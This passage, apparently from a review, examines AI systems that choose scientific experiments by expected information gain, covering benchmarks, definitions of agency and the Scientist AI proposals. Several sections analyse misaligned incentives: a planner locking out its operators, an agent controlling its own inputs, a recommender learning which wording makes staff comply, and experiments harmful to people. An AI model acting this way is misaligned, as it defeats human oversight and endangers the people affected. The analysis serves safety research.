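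Knowledge-seeking agents have no incentive to replace their observations with ones they control. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent control its own inputs. As LessWrong's *delusion box* explains, a reinforcement learner whose utility depends only on its inputs would use the box to show itself the highest reward, whatever happened outside. A knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing by dictating what it sees, because the observation would be certain in advance and have an EIG of zero. Random noise from the box also has an EIG of zero. Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent and concluded that only the knowledge-seeking one behaved completely as expected.

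This argument is sound for an agent that evaluates its plans with a correct model, but it has three weak points in practice:

- The model has to represent the box. A system that mistakes the box's output for a measurement of the world will calculate a gain where there is none.
- Information has to be the objective itself, not a number that the system receives. A reinforcement learner that is still in training and gets "bits gained" as its reward would do best by making that number large. Blau and colleagues avoid this because they calculate rewards only in simulation, and the finished network doesn't need them.
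- The system must not be able to change the target. Suppose the target is whether the well will be contaminated next week, with a 50% chance either way. Pouring in enough chlorine makes the answer almost certainly "no", so entropy falls by nearly 1 bit, although nobody has learned anything about the well as it was. A reward equal to the fall in entropy pays for this, while the mutual information between the target and an observation made after the chlorine is close to zero. The two formulas for EIG agree only when the experiment leaves the target alone.

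### What limits the incentive

A short horizon reduces the value of actions whose benefits come later. In the operator example, blocking the operators is worthwhile only if more than 11 rounds remain. Formal definitions can include such a limit. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), for example, the agent maximizes the information it receives up to a set time and gives no value to anything after that. But if a system always looks 20 rounds ahead, its horizon moves forward each round, and the incentive to block the operators never goes away.

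Fixed menus of experiments limit the incentive more directly. In the search for signal sources, the network could only output the coordinates of the next measurement. It planned over 30 steps, but no sequence of coordinates could buy equipment or stop anyone from switching the network off. All the gains in the table came from fixed menus, so laboratories can get these benefits of planning without giving a system open-ended actions. The protection is weaker when a single design can contain as much as an arbitrary computer program.

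If the budget is fixed and nothing the system does can change it, the system has no reason to seek more time or money. A policy that gets exactly 30 experiments gains nothing by trying to get a 31st. It may still have a reason to make each experiment more informative, as the repair does, or to prevent someone from cutting the series short.

The total EIG also can't exceed the target's initial entropy. If the village well starts with a 50% chance of contamination, a third run of the 90% test adds only 0.120 bits to the 0.742 expected from the first two. After that, only 0.138 bits on average remain to be learned about the question, so staying in operation can't be worth more than that. This limit is much higher for an agent that aims to explore its whole world. It also rises again if the target keeps changing, as when the well might become contaminated at any time.

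But when the score counts only information, an action that preserves a thousandth of a bit and loses none scores higher than doing nothing, even if it locks the operators out. Falling uncertainty therefore protects people only if the score also penalizes interfering with them, whereas excluding the action from the available options works however much information it would preserve.

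## Where the goals come from in working AI systems that choose experiments

In recent systems, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do some of the work of choosing experiments. Nobody has yet shown the Scientist AI running experiments, so evidence about where goals enter has to come from systems like these four:

- BoxingGym is a test of language models as experimenters. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, built ten simulated environments in which a model chooses experiments and then explains what it found.
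- AutoDiscovery starts from a dataset and no research question. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, designed it to look for hypotheses whose test reverses a language model's opinion.
- LLM-AutoSciLab looks for hidden scientific laws. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, use language models to propose rival laws, then run the experiment on which the rivals disagree most.
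- The Model Discovery Agent (MDA) separates the two jobs. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, uses a language model only to propose hypotheses, and chooses experiments with a numerical approximation to EIG.

The table shows who or what supplies each part of the procedure.

| Part | BoxingGym | AutoDiscovery | LLM-AutoSciLab | MDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | The user, in words | Nobody, beyond the choice of dataset | The researchers: find the hidden law | The researcher: predict new experiments |
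| Hypotheses | The language model under test | GPT-4o | Two language models | People first, then a language model |
| Score | The language model's judgement, which the researchers grade by EIG | Reversals in GPT-4o's beliefs | Disagreement between hypotheses | Weighted disagreement between hypotheses |
| Costs | No price per experiment | Limit of 500 hypotheses | Limit on the number of experiments | Limit on the number of experiments |
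| Selection rule | The language model picks | Tree search | Largest disagreement, then refinement | Largest disagreement |
| Execution | Simulator | Code run on stored data | Simulator | Simulator |

### Targets that come with the benchmark

In one BoxingGym environment, the language model studies how a person weighs money now against more money later. Each experiment offers the person a choice between a sum today and a larger sum after a set number of days. Offering $1 today or $100 tomorrow would teach the model very little, because nearly everyone would wait. It would learn more from a choice the person finds difficult.

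The user can ask the model to predict the person's choices or to estimate how steeply the person discounts the future. Gandhi and colleagues grade success at the chosen goal by prediction error and grade the experiments separately by expected information gain (EIG). But whichever goal the user sets, EIG measures information about the simulator's parameters. A model that is told to predict choices, and sensibly tests offers like the ones it will have to predict, could therefore get a lower EIG than one that estimates the discount rate precisely. Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same gap between learning parameters and learning to predict.

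Gandhi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and OpenThinker, with five runs per environment. The models with 32 billion parameters consistently beat those with 7 billion, but all the models struggled with both experiments and explanations. Letting a model write and fit its own statistical programs did not reliably help.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and several generations have followed, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. Murphy has since run MDA with Claude Opus 4.7 on BoxingGym environments and reports strong predictions, although numerical routines did the fitting and chose the experiments.

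The choice of target matters even more in 57 simulated enzyme reactions that Kabra and colleagues built. The experimenter controls seven inputs, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances, and observes the reaction's speed. Kabra and colleagues mainly score whether a system recovers the form of the hidden law. Murphy uses the same reactions but scores how well a system predicts the results of new experiments, because different mechanisms can predict the same results.

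In one of these reactions, the true speed depends only on the amount of enzyme and the concentration of one substance. Murphy reran LLM-AutoSciLab on it with GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model than the GPT-4o-mini used in the original study. After 15 experiments, LLM-AutoSciLab had a formula containing all seven inputs, with a prediction error of 0.018, well below the passing limit of 0.05. MDA's formula contained only the two inputs that matter, but it had the wrong mathematical form and failed with an error of 0.115. The first formula is better for making predictions, though a chemist who wants to know what the reaction depends on would learn more from the second.

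MDA's score also differs from its purpose. Murphy judges MDA by its predictions, but it ranks experiments by how much they are expected to reveal about which hypothesis is true. Murphy acknowledges this and explains that this score is easier to compute. MDA could still use experiments to separate two hypotheses that make the same predictions in every case anyone will ask about.

### Hypotheses from a language model

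LLM-AutoSciLab repeats four steps:

1. A small language model proposes many hypotheses, until the mix of types settles down.
2. A larger one turns these into a leading hypothesis, some alternatives, and a region in which to look for evidence.
3. The system runs the experiment in that region where the predictions differ most.
4. It refits the hypotheses to all the data and checks whether the winner survives when the data are resampled. Once confidence is high enough, it stops separating hypotheses and refines the winner.

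Suppose a reaction's speed is C/(0.1 + C) under one hypothesis and 10C under another, where C is the concentration of the starting substance. At a concentration of 0.001, both predict a speed of about 0.01, so an experiment there would hardly help to tell them apart. At a concentration of 3, they predict 0.97 and 30, so the system would test there.

Kabra and colleagues compared LLM-AutoSciLab with several other methods, using a fixed number of experiments. On NewtonBench, a set of altered physics laws, LLM-AutoSciLab found the right form of the law 67.6% of the time. Bayesian optimization and PySR, a program that searches for formulas, each found it about 24% of the time, although PySR's formulas were numerically accurate 74.5% of the time. LLM-AutoSciLab also fully recovered 31.1% of 45 simulated gene networks, compared with 6.7% for GIES, an established method that works from existing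 data.

The results were closer on the enzyme reactions. LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 35.1% of the laws (20 of 57) and Bayesian experimental design 31.6% (18 of 57). On the 21 hard reactions, the reported percentages correspond to 9 for LLM-AutoSciLab and none for Bayesian design, so Bayesian design led 18 to 11 on the other 36. Kabra and colleagues suggest that Bayesian design failed on the hard reactions because its list of candidate models was too narrow. A fixed list seems to work well when it includes the correct model. When it doesn't, a language model can help, though it seems to do somewhat worse on the familiar cases.

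MDA combines the two. In the enzyme reactions, it starts with nine standard mechanisms and up to 12 proposals from the language model. If the best hypothesis predicts badly, the system prompts the language model for more. In one run this happened after experiments 6 and 15, and a law added the second time sharply reduced the error. This partly solves the problem of the missing hypothesis, but someone still has to set the threshold for how bad the predictions must be, as with CARTOGRAPH.

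Murphy found that MDA needed fewer experiments than LLM-AutoSciLab to reach the same accuracy when both used GPT-5.6 Luna. The comparison covers 115 of 171 attempted runs, because in the rest the version of LLM-AutoSciLab he used could not be evaluated at every budget. The benchmark consists of nine standard mechanisms and 48 combinations. MDA also had help from people, as its starting list apparently contained the same nine mechanisms.

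The language model in MDA never chooses an experiment, but its proposals affect the choice by shaping the prior. By default, every hypothesis on the list starts with equal probability, so proposing extra variants of one mechanism makes that mechanism more probable, just as listing four strains of bacteria made contamination of the well more probable. Explanations that aren't on the list get no probability.

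The language model can also influence the weights by suggesting a range for a hypothesis's unknown numbers. Murphy warns that choosing a narrow range after seeing the data can inflate the evidence for a hypothesis. For example, if a value near 5 fits the data best, narrowing the range from 0–100 to 4–6 can multiply the calculated evidence by about 50. This affects methods that average over the whole range, as MDA does for simulated neurons. For the enzymes, MDA uses a cruder approximation that avoids this particular problem.

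Choosing experiments by disagreement also works only if the hypotheses differ. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 language models for new hypotheses extending 102 published papers. The models, from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Kimi K3 and GPT-5. Each model answered ten times per paper.

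For papers on materials, answers from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means identical. Repeated answers from a single model had a similarity of 0.72. By another measure, ten answers from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and ten answers from ten models to only 3.6. In biology, the counts were 2.6 and 3.1.

Bisht and colleagues think that training models to give answers people like has narrowed the range of ideas the models produce. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it, since it includes no models from before that training. It also has no human comparison, and ten scientists given the same paper might agree just as much. Still, it suggests that adding a second company's model won't do much to fill the gaps in a list of hypotheses, so a mistake that all the hypotheses share would go unnoticed.

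### Surprise to one model

AutoDiscovery goes furthest in letting a machine choose what to investigate. Given a dataset, GPT-4o proposes a hypothesis and an analysis to test it, and the system writes and runs the code. The system asks GPT-4o whether the hypothesis is true 30 times before showing it the result and 30 times after. The hypothesis counts as a surprise if the combined answers move the estimated belief across 50%. A tree search then develops new hypotheses from earlier ones, favouring branches that have produced surprises while still trying less explored ones.

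Agarwal and colleagues show a chain of three hypotheses about a hurricane dataset: property damage did not differ between decades, stronger winds go with more damage, and the femininity of a hurricane's name predicts the damage. The third is their example of a surprise, because the model rated it probably false before the analysis and probably true afterwards.

This score depends on GPT-4o's beliefs. A fact that every meteorologist knows counts as a discovery if GPT-4o had it wrong, and a newer model with different beliefs would lead the search elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that surprising a language model is only a proxy for novelty to people.

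The 50% line also makes AutoDiscovery's score favour reversals of opinion, however slight, over strong confirmation. If GPT-4o says "true" 14 times out of 30 before the result and 17 times after it, the estimated belief moves from 47% to 52% and the hypothesis earns full credit. If the count goes from 16 to 30, the belief moves from 53% to 76% and the hypothesis earns nothing. EIG has no such line and gives credit for settling a question either way.

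A search that rewards surprise may also reward false positives. Suppose 400 of the 500 hypotheses are false and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly supporting a false one. About 20 false hypotheses would then pass. If GPT-4o had correctly rated them unlikely, each one whose test result reversed that rating would count as a success, and the search would go on to explore similar ideas.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the tree search with four simpler search methods on 21 datasets. The tree search found 5% to 29% more surprises and did best on 17 of the datasets. The researchers also asked people with advanced degrees in science, engineering or mathematics to judge the hypotheses. The table compares AutoDiscovery's score with three alternatives, in which GPT-4o directly classifies a hypothesis by whether it is surprising, interesting or useful.

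| What the search rewards | Surprising to people | Rated interest | Rated usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal of GPT-4o's belief | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o calls it surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o calls it interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o calls it useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is good evidence that measuring a change in belief works better than asking a model whether it is surprised. But human judges found AutoDiscovery's hypotheses no more interesting or useful than those from the other searches. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. It may also mean that AutoDiscovery found more surprises but nothing that mattered more to people.

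Agarwal and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to think of a "creative and interesting" experiment and encourage complex statistical tests, although they describe the search as having no specified goal. The prompt thus discourages a simple comparison of two averages before the system calculates any surprise, even though that comparison might answer a more important question.

### Experiments that cost something

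All four systems work in simulators or on stored data, where a failed experiment wastes only computing time. Kabra and colleagues note that their simulations leave out much of the noise, failures and costs of a physical laboratory. When every experiment counts as one unit of a fixed budget, a system can rank experiments without considering price or danger.

Murphy's experiments on diabetes show why this would matter outside a simulator. MDA starts with two six-hour records of a virtual patient's blood sugar. It then chooses four more experiments from a list of 48, which vary the size and timing of a meal and of an insulin dose. Across 30 virtual patients, it predicted the effects of new meals and doses better than two conventional methods and two that asked a language model directly for predictions. Its score measures only how well an experiment separates the hypotheses, so a large dose of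 insulin without food might score very well even though it might kill a real patient. Anyone using the same score in a clinic would have to exclude such doses from the list or make the score account for harm.

In physical laboratories, people usually supply more of the goal. Bisht and colleagues describe work from 2016 in which researchers trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make chemical compounds. The conditions the model selected for making new vanadium selenites worked better than those chosen by experienced chemists. People had set the practical goal of making these compounds, so nobody needed to infer it from the choice of experiments. Automated laboratories can also carry out the experiments, as A-Lab does with new materials, but according to Kabra and colleagues they still need a lot of human effort to form and revise hypotheses.

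### Who picks the problem

Bisht and colleagues argue that current systems are not built for autonomous science, partly because of what they call the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. Machine learning needs numbers to optimize and usually a lot of data, so research that uses it drifts towards problems that have both.

One example is the search for better solid materials to carry charge inside batteries. A system can generate candidates that should conduct ions well, because people can give it a target number for conductivity. It is harder to put a number on whether a factory could make the material cheaply or recycle it. If conductivity is not what limits batteries, even a search that finds excellent conductors could be of little use.

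As evidence, they cite Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied and a 22% fall in engagement between scientists. These figures support the worry about narrowing but don't establish its cause, since AI may have spread fastest in fields that already had plenty of data. They also describe scientists who used AI tools, so they are weak evidence of what an AI system would investigate on its own.

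People still choose the problems, as Bisht and colleagues accept, and they use this point to argue that the systems are not autonomous. In the successes they discuss, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure, people specified the problem and defined success. But this also weakens the claim that the systems favour measurable problems. If a battery company asks only about conductivity, the preference is the company's, and it could hire people to work on manufacturing instead.

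AutoDiscovery's goals are harder to trace to people, because nobody gives it a question. Even so, people chose its 21 datasets, and its instructions limit it to what can be derived from the columns provided, so it can't form hypotheses about things nobody thought to record. People introduced the preference for measurable things when they collected the data, before the search began.

Bisht and colleagues do not think better models alone will solve this. They propose that future systems keep a lasting record of their beliefs and choose the next experiment by expected information gain (EIG). Someone would still have to decide what the system should seek information about. To help with that choice, they suggest training the system on public reviews of papers and research proposals, so that it can learn which questions are worth asking. It would then learn what matters from past reviewers, and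 could also pick up any habit they had of favouring safe and measurable projects.

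## Whether choosing experiments makes a system an agent

LLM-AutoSciLab and MDA already choose each experiment and run it in a simulator without human approval. Whether this makes them agents depends on the definition, because the same system can count as an agent under one definition in use but not another.

### Five tests of agency

In decision theory, a rational agent acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose its actions to maximize expected utility. Bengio and colleagues start from this definition, but the words "as though" make it easy to satisfy, because one can always invent a utility function that fits what a thing does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and so acts as though it were trying to stop the water.

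The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a stricter test, the intentional stance, under which we may treat a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We can already predict everything the rock does from its size and weight, so assuming it has a goal adds nothing. But assuming that a chess engine will try to win helps most people predict its moves far better than anything they could work out from its code.

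Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent causally, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse can step left or right on ice, and it goes right because the cheese is there 90% of the time. If the cheese were on the left 90% of the time instead, and the mouse could find this out, it would go left. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition.

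The same method distinguishes ends from means. The ice sometimes makes the mouse slip the wrong way, and the mouse adjusts for this. If its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would stop adjusting, which shows that its position matters only as a means of getting cheese.

A fourth approach treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better one can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. One can assume any level of competence at pursuing the goal, from hopeless to perfect. A mouse that sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats (0.28 bits), and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69 nats (1 bit). A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

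Bengio and colleagues describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions available to the system.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and act on them. Their test is whether the system breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome of its environment to another, all else equal.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

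They claim that humans risk losing control of an AI only if it has all three. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, restate the pillars and call a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all of them.

### Four arrangements

Different kinds of systems can use the same formula for expected information gain (EIG). A calculator scores a design that someone enters. A recommender searches through many designs and proposes a few to people. A loop runs the top design itself, updates its probabilities and repeats. A planner does the same but chooses each experiment based on the information expected from the whole series of experiments.

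| Test | Calculator | Recommender | Loop | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts as if maximizing utility | Only trivially | Yes, in what it proposes | Yes, for the next experiment | Yes, for the series |
| Intentional stance | The formula predicts better | Helps a little | Helps | Helps most |
| Causal test | Fails | Passes if it learns from what follows its advice | Passes if it can learn or be told what its commands do | Passes together with its training, but a fixed network may fail alone |
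| Graded measure | Zero if nobody acts on the score | Depends on how people respond | High | High, often for means as well as ends |
| Three pillars | Some intelligence, hardly any affordances | Affordances limited to advice | All three, to some degree | All three, with more uses for its affordances |

When the target is whether the well is contaminated, the calculator gives the 90% test a score of 0.531 bits. Changing the accuracy to 70% lowers the score to 0.119. The calculator's output responds to how the test works but not to the output's own effects, so it would print the same numbers if nobody read them. Kenton and colleagues' procedure checks for this by cutting an output off from everything downstream and testing whether it still responds. A real decision stops responding because there is no longer anything to gain. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts the causal definition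 and requires an agent, among other things, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, which the calculator does, and to generate actions towards an objective, which it does not.

The graded measure can give a calculator that only scores experiments the same result as a machine that runs them. Suppose a health officer asks for the scores of opening the box and testing the well, with both questions in the target, and always runs the experiment with the higher score. The assumption that the calculator is trying to maximize information then predicts perfectly which score will be higher, so the calculator gets 1 bit, as much as a machine that ran the better experiment itself. If the officer ran the experiment with the lower score instead, the calculator would print the same numbers and still get 1 bit, because the measure is as high for always reaching the worst outcome as for always reaching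 the best. The causal test gives the better answer, since nothing the officer does changes the scores. MacDermott and colleagues themselves suggest that interventions of this kind could help separate real goals from spurious ones.

When the system is a recommender, people see only the designs it picks out of thousands, so it can rule out a design by leaving it off the list. But a recommender that only ranks designs by expected information gain (EIG) still fails the causal test, because it would keep proposing the well even if the staff misread its labels and opened the box each time.

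A recommender that learns from what happens after its advice is different, because its advice comes to depend on how people respond. Suppose the staff carry out the 90% test only 40% of the times it is recommended, because the well is a long walk away, but carry out a weaker test nearby 90% of the time. If the weaker test gains 0.3 bits, recommending it yields 0.27 bits on average, compared with 0.21 for the 90% test. A recommender trained on the information actually gained would learn to propose the weaker test, and would change its advice if the staff changed their habits. If it also wrote the explanations, it could learn which wording makes people comply.

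Replacing the staff with a simulation doesn't necessarily prevent this. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to train content recommenders on predicted clicks from a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that the system has no reason to influence people. They point out that designers usually build such a model from data about how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people reacted differently, the model would change, and so would the recommendations, so the system could still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

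In a closed loop, no person chooses the experiment from the ranking, and the results go directly back to the system. This changes how the system has to update its beliefs. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) has a system treat its own past actions as interventions, not observations. For example, owners may be more likely to test a well when the water smells bad, so an owner's decision to order a test is evidence of contamination. But a system that ordered the test because of its expected information gain (EIG) should learn nothing about contamination from having ordered it.

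The loop passes the causal test if it has a correct model of its equipment. An engineer might swap two cables so that the command for the well opens the box. If the engineer updates the model to match, the loop sends the other command. If the engineer then disconnects both cables and updates the model again, every command has an EIG of zero, and the accuracy of the well test no longer affects which command the loop sends.

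A loop that always runs the better of two experiments scores 1 bit per choice on the graded measure. The proportional sampler, which opens the box 65% of the time, scores 0.07 bits, and a coin toss between the two experiments scores zero.

For a planner, actions that yield no information can be worth taking for the sake of later ones, as with repairing the faulty instrument. This makes it harder to tell from outside what the planner's goal is. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system looks at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. A planner that only has to decide whether to repair an instrument before a fixed measurement may therefore look just like a system that wants a working instrument for its own sake.

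The causal test gives an unexpected result for some planners, such as the network that Foster and colleagues trained by deep adaptive design, which is fixed once training ends. If someone swapped the cables after that, the network would generally keep sending the same commands, unless its training had included different wirings. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, and about a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues therefore include the process that created the system when they look for goal-directed behaviour. Without that step, a simple greedy loop would count as an agent under the causal test, but a planner that looks 30 experiments ahead would not.

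### Whose preference it is

The argument against calling any of these systems agents is that they only compute a ranking. Once someone has fixed the target, the prior and the model, the EIG of each design can be calculated, and picking the design with the highest EIG doesn't show that the system wants anything. On this view, the preference for learning about the well belongs to the health officer.

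This is right about the calculator, and also about a recommender that answers "which of these experiments would tell us most about the well?". The symmetry test seems to support it. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained with log likelihood, which is the logarithmic score, is not goal-directed, because its training objective follows naturally from making observations. A classifier that gives one class twice the weight has a preference. If the evidence supports a 50% chance of contamination, doubling the weight on "contaminated" makes 67% the best-scoring report. A correct EIG calculation has no such bias towards either answer.

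But questions can also be weighted. If bits about the well count double, testing the well scores 1.062 and opening the box scores 1, which reverses the ranking without distorting any probability. The evidence does not determine these weights, so someone has to choose them before a system can choose between the two experiments.

The preference usually comes from a user or a programmer, but it could still be the system's own. Programmers also gave chess engines their preference for winning, and Bengio and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed. A more useful test is what happens when the person's preference changes. Suppose the village gets piped water and the officer loses interest in the well, but nobody edits the target. Nobody uses the calculator, and people ignore the recommender's list. The loop keeps testing the well and spending the budget, acting on a preference that nobody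 else still has.

The simplest argument that choosing experiments makes a system an agent is that every experiment changes the world. *Agency in Physics* (2020) notes that, in a wide sense, any physical system that affects another can be called an agent. That sense is too wide to be useful here, because it includes a thermometer that slightly cools the water it measures.

A better argument is that if the staff approve every proposal within seconds, the recommender and the staff together do what the loop does. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement from reinforcement learning, in which a "critic" predicts the reward of each action and an "actor" takes the action that the critic rates highest. The critic aims only to predict accurately, and the actor aims only to follow its advice. Kenton and colleagues say that a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly suggests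 that the system isn't trying to influence the world. The combined system can still have a goal when one part only gives accurate advice and the other only follows it.

Whether choosing experiments makes a system an agent depends partly on where people draw the system's boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency always depends on such choices, because one must first decide what is inside the system, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

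Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept a conclusion of that kind and argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, partly because goals come at many levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Likewise, if a loop has used the 90% test on the well many times, its target could be whether the water is contaminated or which strain of bacteria is in it. Adding the typing kit to the menu before the first experiment can separate these two. A loop that targets only contamination won't choose the kit, while a loop that distinguishes four strains will choose it over the 90% test. But no such trial can rule out a target that nobody has thought of.

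These are good reasons to distrust a single number for agency, but they don't make every answer arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues agree that what counts as a decision depends on which variables are in the model. Once people have chosen the variables and the boundary, it is a matter of fact whether the system would send a different command if the cables were swapped. For safety questions, the boundary should include anything that acts on the system's output without review, whether that is a cable or an employee who approves everything.

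### Chess moves and labels

In the LessWrong discussion of Bengio and colleagues' paper, raymond d argued that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. One could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality. People could then make it a player just by labeling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", without changing the model. By the same argument, a program that rates experiments becomes an experimenter when someone connects it to a laboratory.

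The best reply in that discussion is that agents and classifiers differ in how their outputs are selected. An agent's outputs are selected for their effects, so they have to change if people start responding to them differently, while a classifier's outputs are selected by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on the response. For example, if both systems rate moves for a board that always plays the lowest-rated one, a classifier trained on correct ratings keeps giving correct ratings and loses. A player still in training, and rewarded for winning, learns to give its best move the lowest rating. The consequence-invariance requirement in the Scientist AI design relies on the same distinction.

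This reply shows that the two differ in more than name, but the difference it identifies is in how they were trained. Two finished networks that give identical ratings will play identical games, whatever their training rewarded. The classifier's standard is also based on winning, because a good move is one that leads to a win, perhaps 30 moves later. One line of code that plays the top-rated move is enough to turn these ratings into a strong player.

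How a laboratory behaves when connected to a rating program therefore depends on what the program rates. If the program rates only the information from the next step, the laboratory never repairs its faulty instrument. If it rates the total information gained by the end of the series, the laboratory makes the repair, and might also block the operators if that were an option. Connecting the program that looks ahead creates a planner, even though both programs only calculate and neither needs training on the effects of its own ratings.

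Bengio and colleagues accept part of this. They say that even a language model trained only to predict text can serve a goal with suitable scaffolding (code that calls the model and acts on its output). They also warn that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. Their claim that a predictor is not goal-directed is therefore best read as applying to the predictor alone.

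### Preferences about beliefs and preferences about the world

The symmetry test concerns outcomes in the environment, whereas expected information gain depends only on beliefs. A defender could therefore say that even the loop fails the test, because it has no preference among states of the world that leave its beliefs the same.

A program can sometimes learn without affecting much beyond its own processor, for example by analysing stored data. But in a physical experiment, something has to draw the water, an instrument has to respond, and a record has to change before the loop can become less uncertain about the well. The loop can't learn from an experiment while everything else stays the same, so a preference for the information brings with it a preference for the events that deliver it.

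The two kinds of preference still differ, and the method Kenton and colleagues use to separate ends from means can show how. Suppose another laboratory sends a definitive answer about the well. A loop that scores information stops testing, because another test would add nothing, while a system built to get wells tested continues. Now suppose the villagers have decided to ignore any result. The loop still runs the test, because its own uncertainty will fall, but a system that scores experiments by how much they improve the villagers' decision does not. The loop's goal is therefore epistemic, because its score depends on the information itself and not on the testing or the villagers' health.

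A system that chooses experiments only for the information they provide can still harm people. Suppose it has to determine whether a village well is contaminated today, and drilling a borehole would settle this but has a 1% chance of letting sewage in later. A harmless test that is right 99% of the time scores 0.919 bits, and the borehole scores 1 bit, so the system drills. It has no preference about sewage either way, so the small difference in information decides the choice.

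The distinction also depends on where the boundary between the system and its environment is drawn. A machine stores its beliefs in physical memory. If that memory counts as part of the environment, the loop directly prefers one state of its environment to another. Otherwise, its preference for a tested well over an untested one is only derived from its preference about beliefs. A defender could reply that "all else equal" limits the symmetry test to preferences that are not derived from others. But then a loop that drills through the village's water supply to gain a twelfth of a bit of information is not goal-directed, so this narrow reading is a poor guide to which systems are safe to connect to a laboratory.

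## How the Scientist AI proposals handle experiment choice

LawZero, the nonprofit developing the Scientist AI, wants it to speed up scientific research, which requires somebody to choose experiments. Yoshua Bengio's team has addressed this choice in three documents. In February 2025 they described a neural network that proposes experiments. In March 2026 they wrote that the system runs no experiments and has no drive to run them. In July 2026 they gave a safety argument for the Predictor and left experiments to the code or people around it.

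### The experiment generator of February 2025

The 2025 proposal treats research as a cycle. The Scientist AI gives each theory a probability based on how simple it is and how well it explains the existing data. It then proposes experiments that could distinguish between the leading theories. People perform or simulate these experiments, and the results are added to the data for the next round. Bengio and colleagues call an experiment informative if it is likely to reduce uncertainty about the theories. The score is therefore expected information gain (EIG), and the target quantity is which theory is true.

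Nobody can list every possible experiment, so they propose two extra networks. An estimator predicts the EIG of any design, and a generator, trained as a GFlowNet, samples designs with a probability that rises with that prediction. Producing one training example for the estimator takes three steps:

1. An exploratory version of the current generator samples a candidate experiment.
2. The Scientist AI samples a theory relevant to that experiment, according to the current probabilities of the theories.
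3. The Scientist AI samples an outcome, assuming that the theory is correct and that someone has run the experiment.

The system then divides the probability of that outcome under the sampled theory by the outcome's overall probability. The estimator learns to predict the logarithm of this ratio.

In the village well example, the chance of contamination is 50% and the test is right 90% of the time. The log ratio is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits when the sampled result is right and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322 bits when it is wrong. A network trained to minimize squared error over many such examples will predict close to their average, 0.531 bits, which is the test's EIG. The generator can then use the network's predictions as approximate rewards for each design, without simulating many theories and outcomes.

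In the second step, somebody has to decide which theories are relevant, and that choice sets the target. If the theories distinguish 16 strains of bacteria, the typing kit scores 2 bits, and a generator that samples in proportion to EIG picks it over the 90% test 79% of the time. If they distinguish only clean water from contaminated, it never picks the kit. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system specialized in one scientific domain may be enough for most research. Choosing a domain narrows the target but doesn't settle this case, because a microbiologist might reasonably ask either question.

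The reward covers one experiment at a time, so the generator would not increase its reward by blocking its operators to protect later rounds. This safeguard would disappear if engineers rewarded the total gain from a series of experiments, or let a single design contain a series of steps.

Bengio and colleagues add a Guardrail because informative experiments can be dangerous. The Guardrail uses the Scientist AI a second time, to estimate the probability that a design would violate some plausible reading of a safety rule, and rejects the design if that probability is too high. Without a Guardrail, a proportional sampler choosing between the harmless 99% test and the borehole, which has a 1% risk of letting sewage in, would drill 52% of the time.

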